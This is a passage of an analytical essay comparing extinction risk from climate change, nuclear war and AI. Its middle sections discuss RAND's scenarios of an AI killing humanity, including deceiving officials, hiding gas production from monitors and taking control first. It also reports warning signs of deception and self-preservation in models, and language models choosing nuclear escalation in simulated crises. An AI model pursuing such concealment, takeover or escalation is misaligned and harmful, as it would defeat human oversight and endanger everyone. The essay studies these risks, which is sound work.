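Kemp and colleagues say that scientists have studied mild warming much more than severe warming. They define extreme climate change as 3°C or more by 2100, which is only slightly above UNEP's current projection. Fewer than a tenth of the references to temperature rise in IPCC reports concern warming of 3°C or above. Yet more than 60% of the IPCC authors who responded to a *Nature* survey expected at least that much. Of 2,143 papers on climate and health, 189 discussed extreme effects or wider crises such as famine and war.

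They give several reasons for the gap. Governments asked for research on 1.5 and 2°C because those are the limits in the Paris agreement. Climate scientists dislike appearing alarmist, and the IPCC works by consensus, which favours caution. Chains of disasters are also harder to study than single ones. They want researchers to study the extreme states the planet could enter, how these could cause mass death, the weaknesses that would let a crisis spread through societies, and how climate change would combine with other dangers. They also propose that the IPCC write a special report on catastrophic climate change.

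Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that scientists should study societal collapse and extinction, but argued that both the IPCC and public debate already overemphasise catastrophic scenarios. Their example was the highest of the IPCC's main emissions scenarios, which Kemp considers increasingly unlikely now that renewable energy is cheap. Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, feared that the proposed research could make the problem look hopeless and discourage people from acting. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, maintained that the risks were plausible, neglected and safe to study.

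Both sides may be right about the literature. There may well be too many studies of implausibly high emissions and too few of what severe warming, whatever its cause, would do to governments and food supplies. For example, a scientist can use the highest emissions scenario to project maize yields without asking whether failed harvests would start a war.

Some of the disagreement is also about what "extinction threat" means. Kemp and colleagues use the term for anything that contributes plausibly and significantly to the total risk of extinction. Climate change could meet that definition even if it couldn't kill everyone on its own, for example by making nuclear war more likely. Someone who says climate change is not an extinction threat may only mean that heat and hunger would leave survivors.

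### The case that people would survive

Severe warming would leave large areas habitable. The philosopher Toby Ord concluded that its direct effects would not make the whole Earth uninhabitable, and he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at 1 in 1,000. William MacAskill, also a philosopher, concluded that large-scale farming would still be possible. The journalist David Wallace-Wells, author of *The Uninhabitable Earth*, also expects people to survive.

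Kemp objects that Ord and MacAskill answered whether the planet would stay habitable, which is an easier question than whether humanity would survive. People can die out on a habitable planet if war, disease and hunger kill them. This is a fair criticism of anyone who concludes that the risk is negligible just because land would remain habitable. But habitable land still matters a great deal, because something other than the climate would have to kill the people living on it.

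Warming is also slow enough for people to adapt, unlike the sudden cold of a nuclear winter. Farmers can breed new crops, cities can build cooling centres and sea walls, and families can move. If the population still fell by 2% every year, it would take about 700 years to drop from eight billion to 5,000. The decline would have to continue throughout, even though a shrinking population would burn less fuel and free land for the survivors.

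Finally, no collapse in recorded history has come close to ending the species. Drought and changes in climate contributed to the fall of dozens of states, including the Assyrian and Western Roman empires. In each case many people died or left, but others went on farming nearby. Kemp notes, however, that the climate shifts of the past five thousand years were mostly regional and mild. Warming now affects every continent at once, so a hungry population may not find a prosperous neighbour to trade with or flee to. Humanity's survival of regional droughts is therefore only modest reassurance that it would survive in a world 4°C warmer.

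### What slowness costs

Slow change gives people time to adapt, but it also lets them put off dealing with the cause. Every five years of emissions at the current level adds about 0.1°C to peak warming, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*. An increase that small is unlikely to bring down a government, but fifty years at that rate would add a full degree. A coal power station built today can run for decades, and its owners have a reason to oppose any law that would close it early.

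Some of the damage caused by the delay would remain after it ended. The West Antarctic ice sheet may begin to shrink irreversibly at about 2°C of warming, and it would not regain its present form even if temperatures later returned to today's level. Forests and soils now absorb part of the carbon dioxide people emit, but heat, drought and fire can turn them into sources of it. If that happened widely, future governments would have to cut emissions further to limit warming to the same level.

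Adaptation needs money, trade and competent government, and a long ecological decline could erode all of these. Kemp and colleagues use the term latent risk for a danger that does little harm in good times but becomes serious after some other disaster. For example, a rich country that has overfished its waters can buy food elsewhere, but survivors of a nuclear winter might starve for lack of fish. Reflecting sunlight with particles also creates a latent risk. It might improve the most likely future but make the worst one deadlier, because the method is safe only as long as somebody keeps it going.

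### A disaster without a launch order

Ecological collapse could happen without anyone ordering it, through countless choices about what to burn, clear and build, most of them reasonable for the people who made them. Responsibility is far from equal, though. Kemp points out that ten emitters account for over 75% of all historical emissions, and that fossil fuel companies spent decades undermining public trust in climate science. Preventing collapse therefore means permanently changing the behaviour of fairly few governments and industries, since no single agreement or averted crisis would be enough.

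The harm has also already begun. Floods in Pakistan affected more than 6.9 million people in 2025, and between January 2023 and September 2025 about 84% of the world's coral reef area experienced enough heat to cause bleaching. Researchers can check their models against events, which makes the danger easier to study than a takeover by an AI that does not yet exist. The present harm also gives people reasons to act besides preventing extinction. By one estimate that Kemp cites, soot and other fine particles from fossil fuels caused about 10 million early deaths in 2012, so burning less would save lives even if climate change did less damage than expected.

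Ecological collapse seems unlikely to kill the last humans by itself, but it could raise the chance that something else does. Hunger and migration could help start a war, and the survivors would have to rebuild in a hotter world with poorer soil and fewer fish. Cutting emissions would therefore reduce the risk of extinction even if heat and hunger alone could never cause it.

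## Could an AI kill everyone with nuclear weapons, disease or heat?

In May 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They examined how an AI might try to kill everyone with nuclear weapons, disease or a hotter climate, and whether anyone would survive each attempt. They thought people would probably survive the nuclear weapons, could not rule out extinction by disease, and found that deliberate heating could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

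### A hypothesis to disprove

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer, the lead author, describes how his team tried to work out in detail how an AI could end humanity. They didn't estimate a probability because they doubted that forecasts of the risk were much use to policymakers. The team was sceptical that AI would cause extinction, and their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which it is conclusively an extinction threat. People seemed too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread for an AI to kill them all with any tools it might have.

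RAND counted only the death of the whole species as extinction. It asked whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. It therefore examined the step that Carlsmith's calculation leaves out, between an AI trying to kill everyone and the last survivor dying.

One convincing scenario would disprove the hypothesis, but ruling out scenarios can't prove it, because an AI might use a method that nobody had examined. The hypothesis also includes the word "conclusively", so a scenario that might well kill everyone, but isn't certain to, would not disprove it.

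### Firing every warhead

The team considered three ways an AI might bring about a nuclear war, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length. A government might deliberately give AI a part in its launch decisions. An AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, either with propaganda about an enemy or with false technical data. Or an AI might gain unauthorised control of nuclear systems.

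Vermeer and his colleagues thought humanity would most likely survive even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. People live in too many places for the explosions to hit everyone, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. Even if the AI targeted the areas with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Some people would live through the nuclear winter and could restore the population.

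Assuming that all 12,000 warheads explode favours the AI, since about 2,400 are retired. But 12,000 is nearly three times the number of weapons in the largest war that famine researchers have modelled, so fewer people might survive RAND's case than the billion or so who survive in that study. The comparison with the dinosaurs is not very reassuring either, because a smaller disaster could still kill a particular species. An AI that wanted extinction might also attack remote countries that no government would bother to bomb.

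RAND's conclusion still seems right, because the warheads would have to destroy every community that could feed itself, including very small ones.

### Disease and isolated communities

RAND did consider a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. Natural plagues have killed enormous numbers of people without ending humanity, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. But the team judged that engineered diseases could probably approach 100% lethality, and that an AI could spread them around the world quickly.

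Reaching everyone would be harder than making the disease deadly. Once people recognised the danger, some communities would cut themselves off. If only one person in 100,000 were isolated in time, about 80,000 people would survive even if the disease killed everyone else. The AI would then have to infect the survivors or kill them another way.

The AI would have to find the survivors while the disease was killing the workers it relied on. RAND expected the infrastructure that AI depends on to shut down once enough people had died. The faster the disease spread, the less time the AI would have before that happened.

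The team could not rule this out as an extinction risk, but could not determine whether it was a likely one. It did not find that an AI could carry out the whole plan. The uncertainty still matters because better robots could remove the AI's dependence on human staff, whereas the number of warheads would continue to limit a nuclear attack.

### Gases stronger than carbon dioxide

According to RAND, an AI that only sped up ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people would move to places that stayed habitable, near the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for humans.

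Isolation would not help, because a remote island shares its air with everyone else. A sealed refuge that grew its own food might last for a while, but it would have to keep working until the gases cleared.

In a passage quoted by The Sociable, the team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". It added that AI's role was unclear, since people with enough factories could do the same thing. The hypothesis therefore held only in a narrow sense, because RAND had found a way to kill everyone but had not shown that AI was what would make it possible.

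The amount of gas would make the plan hard to hide. Making 300 million tonnes would take 300 years at a million tonnes a year, and finishing in ten years would require 30 million tonnes a year. An AI would have to hide this production from international monitors, because governments that discovered it early could close or destroy the factories. RAND concluded that nobody could do this by accident.

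### Several methods at once

RAND examined each method separately, but acknowledged that a capable attacker might combine them, so that one killed people another had missed. A small group of survivors would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

Combining methods would add less if they spared the same people. Suppose a disease spares one person in 10,000 and a war spares one in 1,000. If the two were unrelated, 800 people out of eight billion would survive both. But a community remote enough to escape the disease would probably also escape most of the bombs. If everyone who escaped the disease also escaped the war, 800,000 people would be left. Extreme heat would add more to a combination, because it would reach people whose remoteness had protected them from the disease and the bombs.

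### The four requirements

From the three cases, RAND derived four things that an AI would need in order to kill everyone.

- **An objective.** The AI must aim at extinction, because none of the three methods would go far enough by accident.
- **Control of physical systems.** It must control the equipment that creates the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical factories.
- **Human help and concealment.** It must persuade or deceive people into helping, and hide what it is doing for long enough to succeed.
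- **Independence from people.** It must keep working as society collapses, because it would still have survivors to find.

RAND concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail, but thought that developers might create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. The four are not independent, which could make an AI with all of them more likely. If each had a 30% chance of being present by some date and they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 0.8%. If a single advance tended to bring all of them together, that chance could be as high as 30%.

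Nuclear war and ecological collapse can begin without an actor that meets these requirements, as the table shows.

| Requirement | Nuclear war | Ecological collapse |
|---|---|---|
| An aim of extinction | Unnecessary: leaders may want to win, or may react to a false alarm | Unnecessary: people burn fuel and clear land for ordinary reasons |
| Control of physical systems | Governments already have it | Companies, governments and households already have it |
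| Human help and concealment | Crews obey orders, and a war needs no long deception | The damage continues although everyone can see it |
| Independence from people | Unnecessary: soot stays in the air after the launch crews are dead | Unnecessary for damage already done, but new emissions fall as people die |

Nuclear war and ecological collapse are therefore much easier to start than a deliberate extinction by AI. But each is likely to stop short of extinction, because nobody is trying to reach the last survivors. Most of RAND's requirements concern getting from billions of deaths to no survivors.

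Sienicki and Sienicki give a different list for AI systems that act on their own: capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence. The list does not include an intention to kill, and they do not treat every item as necessary, because a single action could start a process that continued without the AI's further involvement. RAND's heat scenario partly supports them, because once enough gas was in the air, people would keep dying even if the AI had stopped working.

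RAND's claim that an AI would need extinction as an objective also applies only while governments can still intervene. It rests on the attacker having to hide production on such a scale, which would have to be deliberate. If an AI had already taken over, it could change the atmosphere for some industrial purpose without hiding anything, and people would die as a side effect. RAND's list therefore fits an AI that is attacking a functioning civilization better than one that has already defeated it.

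### Methods nobody has thought of

A month after the study appeared, the Existential Risk Observatory (2025), which studies threats to humanity's survival, argued in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the team had no reason to suppose an advanced AI would limit itself to these three methods. The Observatory was not convinced that people could predict the plans of something vastly cleverer than themselves.

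The objection has some historical support. A list made in 1900 of every way to destroy a city would have left out nuclear weapons, because nobody had discovered fission. But a reader of the Observatory's post pointed out that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and asked for an example of a strategy that would work, which the post did not give.

Nobody can test a method that nobody can describe. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that critics of AI development have no standard argument or single text to answer. They had an interest in the dispute, since they wrote the piece in November 2025 for the website of their company, Mechanize, after critics told them that its work would destroy the world. Their complaint still applies to appeals to unknown methods, because such appeals could be made equally well against any evidence of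 safety.

Unknown methods are a reason to think the risk is higher than RAND's three cases suggest, but we don't know how much higher. Any new method would also have to reach people who live far apart and are trying to stay alive, the same problem that limits disease and nuclear weapons.

### Control before extinction

The Observatory's other main objection, a more damaging one, is that conquerors seldom kill everyone in a territory to take it over. They show enough strength to make resistance look pointless. The post gives the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the Netherlands' nine million inhabitants. The country then surrendered.

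Once in control, the AI could cause extinction by any means and over any period. It would no longer need to hide, and it could make people build whatever it lacked. One commenter on the post added that it would have no reason to hurry, since it might stay in control for billions of years.

Rotterdam is an imperfect comparison because a German army had already invaded the Netherlands, and the Dutch government continued the war from London. An AI would need to control every country, as well as people who live largely outside the reach of any government. One reader also objected that the Observatory had changed the question, because RAND had deliberately limited itself to techniques that could kill everyone.

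That defence is fair to RAND's study but does not justify its broader conclusion. Vermeer's article is about whether AI could really kill off humans, and one way it could do so is by taking control first. The obstacles RAND identified would then be much smaller.

Even if an AI took control, extinction would not be certain. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill a large share of humanity, but thinks extinction is unlikely. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. After a takeover, extinction would depend less on the AI's abilities than on its goals, which RAND did not examine.

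### How close AI was by late 2026

No public evidence from 2026 shows an AI system aiming at human extinction. Experts generally agree that today's chatbots are not plotting to end the world, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The models that broke into real systems that year were recklessly pursuing tasks people had given them. But an AI would not have to develop the goal of extinction on its own, because a person could give it that goal.

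How much control an AI has over physical systems depends partly on what people choose to hand over to it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a race between the United States and China would leave less time for decisions in a crisis and so encourage states to automate nuclear launches. Several states have given assurances that they won't do this. Rendall and his colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would hold back, since the Soviet Union built a system to automate part of the decision and a weaker state might feel it needed one.

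AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* gives reasons to expect more restraint. An enemy could manipulate the data an AI relied on, and there are no past nuclear wars to train one on. These are good reasons for a government to keep people in charge, but a frightened government might ignore them. Rendall and colleagues also mention the danger of manipulation, and worry that leaders may not recognise it and may rely on AI too heavily.

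Governments and companies have more ordinary reasons to connect AI to power grids, factories and water supplies. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes a path to catastrophe in which people deliberately install AI in critical systems and then lose control of those systems, so the AI would not have to break in. RAND has since written an exercise to help officials think through a response to an AI that controls robots, drones, and water and power supplies. The exercise is not evidence that such an event is likely.

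Evidence about concealment is mixed. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* lists deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication as warning signs that researchers have already found in advanced models. It adds that experts disagree on which abilities would lead to a loss of control. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios cites, concluded that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown.

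That conclusion may not last long. A secret ten-year industrial project would take one person about 20,000 working hours. If the 27-hour time horizon that METR measured in November 2026 kept doubling at the same rate, it would reach 20,000 hours in a little under three years. This calculation overstates the models' abilities, because a secret project would involve factories, suppliers and people trying to uncover it, unlike most of METR's tasks.

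Independence from people looks furthest away. Another RAND publication raises the possibility that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from becoming the bodies of hostile AI systems. Such robots might suddenly give an AI some control over the physical world. But to do without people, an AI would also need machines that could mine materials, make chips, and repair power stations and one another. A warehouse robot built to carry boxes could do very little of this, whatever software it ran.

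Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better surveillance for pandemics and more research on AI safety. These measures would make several of RAND's scenarios harder to carry out, and most would also protect against human attackers. He opposes shutting down AI development because he thinks a shutdown makes sense only if people care little about AI's benefits. This claim is too strong, because someone could value the benefits highly and still accept a delay while developers learned to control the systems.

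## How each route changes the odds of the others

Delaying AI would give developers more time to make it safe, but the world would also have to live longer with nuclear weapons and a warming climate before any advanced AI could help with either. A nuclear or ecological disaster might come early enough to prevent AGI, and AI or ecological damage might help cause a nuclear war. If two routes combine, it is hard to say which caused the deaths.

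### A disaster before AGI

If a nuclear war or an ecological collapse permanently ended advanced technology, nobody would ever build AGI. Suppose that such a disaster has a fixed chance h of happening each year, that AGI has a fixed chance a of arriving each year, and that the two never happen in the same year. The chance that a year passes with neither is then 1 − h − a. The disaster can come first by happening in the first year, or in the second year after a year with neither, and so on. Its total chance of coming first is

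h + (1 − h − a)h + (1 − h − a)²h + … = h / (h + a).

If the annual chance of the disaster (h) is 0.2% and the annual chance of AGI (a) is 5%, the chance that the disaster comes first is 0.2/5.2, or about 4%. Out of 1,000 such worlds, two would have the disaster in the first year and 50 would get AGI. The other 948 would face the same odds the next year, and so on, until the disaster had come first in about 38 of the 1,000.

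These figures are only illustrations. An h of 0.2% could come from a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war and a one-in-five chance that such a war would permanently prevent AGI. The 1% is one of the published estimates for accidental war. One in five is probably too high, because even a severe nuclear winter would leave survivors who might rebuild.

The sooner AGI is likely to arrive, the less time there is for a disaster to come first. With h still at 0.2%, the chance that the disaster comes first is 17% if AGI has a 1% chance of arriving each year, 2% if AGI has a 10% chance, and 1% if it has a 20% chance. In Vinge's scenario of renewed nuclear confrontation, AGI never arrives, so a is zero and the formula gives 100%, because any disaster with a constant yearly risk eventually happens if nothing else ends that risk.

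Real risks change over time. The chance of nuclear war jumps during a crisis, and the chance of AGI rises as AI improves. Ecological collapse is very unlikely to end technology next year but could become more likely to do so later in the century, so it has little chance of preventing an AGI that arrives soon.

The small chance that an early disaster prevents AGI also does little to lower the overall risk from AGI. If AGI had a 10% chance of killing everyone once it arrived, a 4% chance that it never arrived would lower the overall risk only to 9.6%. In the other 96% of futures, states could still fight a nuclear war after AGI was built.

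### AI in nuclear command

The formula assumes that h stays the same as AGI approaches, but AI could raise h by making nuclear war more likely. This would happen most directly if states gave AI a part in launch decisions. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of these decisions.

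In November 2026 the United States and China appeared to go further. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026). China said in its account of the talks that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in December. But Voice of America found no mention of the agreement Bessent described in any written statement released after the talks. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026).

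Even a firm agreement that forbade machines to launch missiles by themselves would leave a large gap, because a president could still depend on a machine's warning that an attack was under way. With only minutes to decide and no other way to check the warning, the president would have little real control over the decision.

AI might also make accidental war less likely. Rendall and colleagues accept that it could be less prone than people to the emotions and misperceptions that distort decisions in a crisis. But they warn that it might overlook things people grasp intuitively, and that a cyberattack could compromise one side's systems without that side noticing. Nobody knows which effect would be larger.

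### Language models in simulated crises

Two experiments from 2026 suggest what advice today's models might offer. Jensen and colleagues tested eight language models from American and Chinese developers on 151 written scenarios, putting each question to every model five times. In 76 of the scenarios, a nuclear-armed state had to choose among five responses to a crisis, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers on escalation, but to threaten their use in 8 to 22%, depending on the model.

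On average, a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of the prompts, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference might be reasonable, because real states have different nuclear policies. The most consistent model on these prompts, Google's Gemini, also chose nuclear use most often.

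In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players announced an intended action and privately chose their actual one. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached three levels of escalation. Tactical weapons are meant for military targets near the fighting, while strategic weapons threaten the enemy's homeland.

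| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so time pressure may not fully explain the difference.

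The two experiments' results differ partly because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, whereas Payne counted whole games, which lasted about 16 turns on average. A 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn would give about a 28% chance of at least one use over 16 turns. That is still far below Payne's figures, perhaps because his models faced an opponent and could win or lose.

Neither experiment measures the chance of a real war. Jensen and colleagues had no human experts' answers to compare with the models', and Payne's models may have taken risks because they were playing a game. The models are also older than the best ones of late 2026. But the results give governments good reason not to assume that a model will favour restraint or give the same advice twice.

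### A race that tempts a rival to strike first

AI could help cause a war, because governments might fight over who gets it first. Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race between the United States and China for superintelligence. A country could lose the race, the race could start a war, or humanity could lose control of the winner's AI.

AI could make war more likely by making it harder for rivals to judge each other's strength. Spies can count planes and missiles, but nobody can measure the military value of an AI system nearly as well, so both sides might expect to win. A government might also fear that its rival's AI would soon be able to find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or shoot down every missile it fired. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence that tried this, but a frightened government might still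 launch early in a crisis, even if its fears were wrong.

A state might attack a rival before the rival finished building its AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that states will sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance. It calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, compares it to the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argues that it could deter states from making such a bid. But sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and the leading data centres are in countries with nuclear weapons.

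Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that anyone would go so far. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not stop a rival's programme, and a government seems unlikely to risk nuclear war over work that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Evidence that persuaded leaders to take superintelligence seriously could therefore also tempt them to attack.

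The race to superintelligence may be partly imaginary. Rendall and colleagues find neither the secrecy nor the tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and China is not clearly acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to get there first. It might start racing if it believed the United States was. Rendall and colleagues recommend joint research on AI safety, which would make it more likely that whoever built superintelligence first knew how to control it.

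### Ecological stress and war

The evidence that ecological stress could cause a nuclear war is weaker. Climate change can worsen conflict in badly governed or divided countries, but most of them have no nuclear weapons. The Stanford Existential Risk Initiative's *Extinction Scenarios for 2075* includes a future in which famine, extreme weather, war and disease reinforce one another until only a fifth of the 2025 population is left. According to its introduction, people who study such risks separately miss the way one sets off another. The scenario illustrates this point but isn't evidence of how likely such a chain is.

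Even a small effect of ecological collapse on the risk of nuclear war would matter if it lasted. If droughts and migration raised the yearly chance of nuclear war from 1% to 1.5%, the chance of a war within fifty years would rise from 39% to 53%. Most of the additional wars would probably leave survivors, so the chance of extinction would rise by much less.

### Risks that accumulate and risks run once

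Advanced AI might also make the other disasters less likely. It could help governments monitor arms agreements and make promises that their rivals would believe. Bostrom (2026) adds in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a well-aligned superintelligence could help counter new biological weapons and warn leaders about the consequences of major decisions. The warnings would help only if leaders listened, and people would first have to survive the creation of the AI.

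Whether this is a reason to hurry depends on the distinction between state risks and step risks, which Bostrom popularised in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and *State vs. step risk* summarises. A state risk comes from remaining in a dangerous condition, so it accumulates with time. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition, and moving more slowly does not in itself increase the danger. The creation of superintelligence is perhaps the clearest example.

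Nuclear war is a state risk, because the total risk grows with every year that missiles are ready to launch. Ecological collapse is mostly a state risk too, but its yearly risk also rises as greenhouse gases build up. Delaying AGI therefore makes both more likely to happen before AI can help. The delay makes AGI safer only if people use the time to reduce its dangers.

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) compares the risk of launching a superintelligence with the risk of other disasters while humanity waits. Let h be the yearly risk that some other disaster ends humanity, and r(t) the risk that a superintelligence launched after t years does so. Humanity's chance of surviving both is e^(−ht) × (1 − r(t)). Waiting lowers the first factor and raises the second. If safety research reduces r at a constant proportional rate k per year, waiting stops improving the chance of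 survival once r has fallen to h / (h + k).

With an h of 0.1% and a k of 10%, that threshold is about 1%. If the launch risk started at 20%, humanity would do best to wait about thirty years. With an h of 1%, the threshold would be about 9% and the best delay only about eight years. The best delay depends heavily on how often the other disasters would kill everyone. Nuclear war and ecological collapse would both probably leave survivors, so the lower value of h seems more realistic, which supports a longer delay.

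A government might accept a much higher risk from launching an AGI than is good for humanity, because a nuclear war could destroy the government even if humanity survived. Better safety research could make this problem worse. If a new technique cut the risk from 12% to 8%, a government willing to accept 9% would launch the AGI immediately, although humanity would do better to wait.

In 2014 Bostrom thought the state risks of a world without advanced AI were low compared with the step risk of creating it, so he did not welcome faster progress in computer hardware. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online discussion of his book, reports a reply from Kenzi Amodei. She pointed to the "Great Filter", the idea that something prevents nearly all life from spreading visibly through space. If civilizations usually meet that obstacle before they build AI, the state risks may be higher than Bostrom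 thought.

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom is more favorable to speed, but he considers only the interests of people alive today. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have 1,400 if they survived its launch. Launching it at once would then lengthen the average life as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%, because even a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances, although at 58 he is one of the people whose lives a fast launch is meant to lengthen.

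In Bostrom's calculation, the main danger of waiting is ageing and disease, which kill most of the 170,000 people who die every day but do not threaten the species. He also leaves the question of future generations for later work. His calculation is therefore of little help in working out how to minimise the risk of extinction, and even under his own assumptions it often favours a delay of a few years.

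Faster progress could still lower the total risk by shortening the "time of perils", the period in which civilization either becomes secure or perishes (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025, *Existential Risk and Growth*). A yearly risk of 1% adds up to 63% over a century, while 2% a year adds up to only 45% over thirty years. But this helps only if the danger ends. Bostrom notes that superintelligence may arrive through a gradual spread of more capable systems rather than a single launch. If each new generation brought its own danger, AI would become a state risk too.

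### Which route gets the deaths

Suppose an AI warning system misclassifies a satellite launch as an attack. The officers on duty trust it, their president orders retaliation, and the nuclear winter and its aftermath eventually kill everyone. This disaster counts as nuclear war if we classify it by the final weapon, or as an AI disaster if we classify it by the first cause. It doesn't count as runaway AGI, because the operators could have switched the system off.

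Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* classes a nuclear war provoked by AI monitoring as war, separately from AI takeover, because human decisions are the main cause. In a 2019 survey of researchers, going by the median answers, about 40% of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI fell on war, misuse and a category called "other". Defining "AI risk" as takeover alone would therefore leave out a large part of what worried the respondents, although their median confidence in their answers was only 2 on a scale up to 7.

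Payne's simulations record every choice, yet they contain a similar puzzle. In both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, the model chose an extreme level of escalation short of the maximum, and a simulated accident then raised it to the maximum. Neither the choice nor the accident alone would have caused all-out war.

A made-up example shows how much the rule for counting matters. Suppose humanity dies out in 7% of possible futures. AI kills everyone without nuclear weapons in 4% of futures, a nuclear war kills everyone without AI involvement in 1%, and an AI error starts the fatal nuclear war in 2%.

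| Rule for counting | AI | Nuclear war | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| By first cause | 6% | 1% | 7% |
| By final weapon | 4% | 3% | 7% |
| Every route that played a part | 6% | 3% | 9% |

In this example, AI looks six times as dangerous as nuclear war when counting by first cause, but only a third more dangerous when counting by final weapon. Estimates of AI's share of the total risk, such as those from the LEAP forecasting panel, also depend on the counting method. Here the share is 86% by first cause and 57% by final weapon.

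Adding up the probabilities of every route that played a part gives 9%, which is too high because it counts the 2% chance that both played a part twice. The correct total is P(AI) + P(nuclear war) − P(both). Someone who takes the AI figure from one study and the nuclear war figure from another usually can't make this correction, because the overlap can't be calculated from those two figures alone.

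Forecasters could avoid some of the confusion by estimating the total risk first, and then how far it would fall if one danger disappeared. In the example, removing every danger from AI would prevent extinction in at most 6% of futures, and removing nuclear weapons would prevent it in at most 3%. The real reductions would be smaller, because people who escaped one disaster would still face the others. If humanity avoided the wars that AI errors would have started, but a later AI takeover killed everyone in a tenth of those futures, the total risk would fall by 1.8 percentage points instead of 2.

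## What forecasters say about the relative odds

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI whose goals conflict with ours, about 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 6 from all dangers combined. He warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if his figure for AI were three times too high and his figure for nuclear war three times too low, AI would still be about 11 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe.

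Ord's estimates were one person's judgements, and they covered permanent collapse and lasting loss of control as well as extinction. Researchers have since asked large groups of people for forecasts, mostly about deaths. These groups also rate AI as more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, but the gap is much smaller than in Ord's estimates.

### The 2022 tournament

The largest direct comparison of AI and nuclear war comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which had 169 participants. According to Williams, who summarised some of the results, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Hadshar, who wrote about the AI forecasts, reverses these numbers, but her own table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so Williams must be right. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI, and 13 in nuclear weapons.

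The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. They later worked in teams, where they could argue with one another and revise their forecasts. Each team also wrote a summary of the strongest arguments for its median forecast and for higher and lower ones.

The organisers could not reward accurate forecasts about 2100 until 2100, so for questions about years after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which people also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will answer and score better the closer they get. People who do well at this also tend to be accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether the same is true over many decades. The institute also gave prizes for good explanations, to see whether the two groups could persuade each other.

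### More likely to kill billions, less likely to kill everyone

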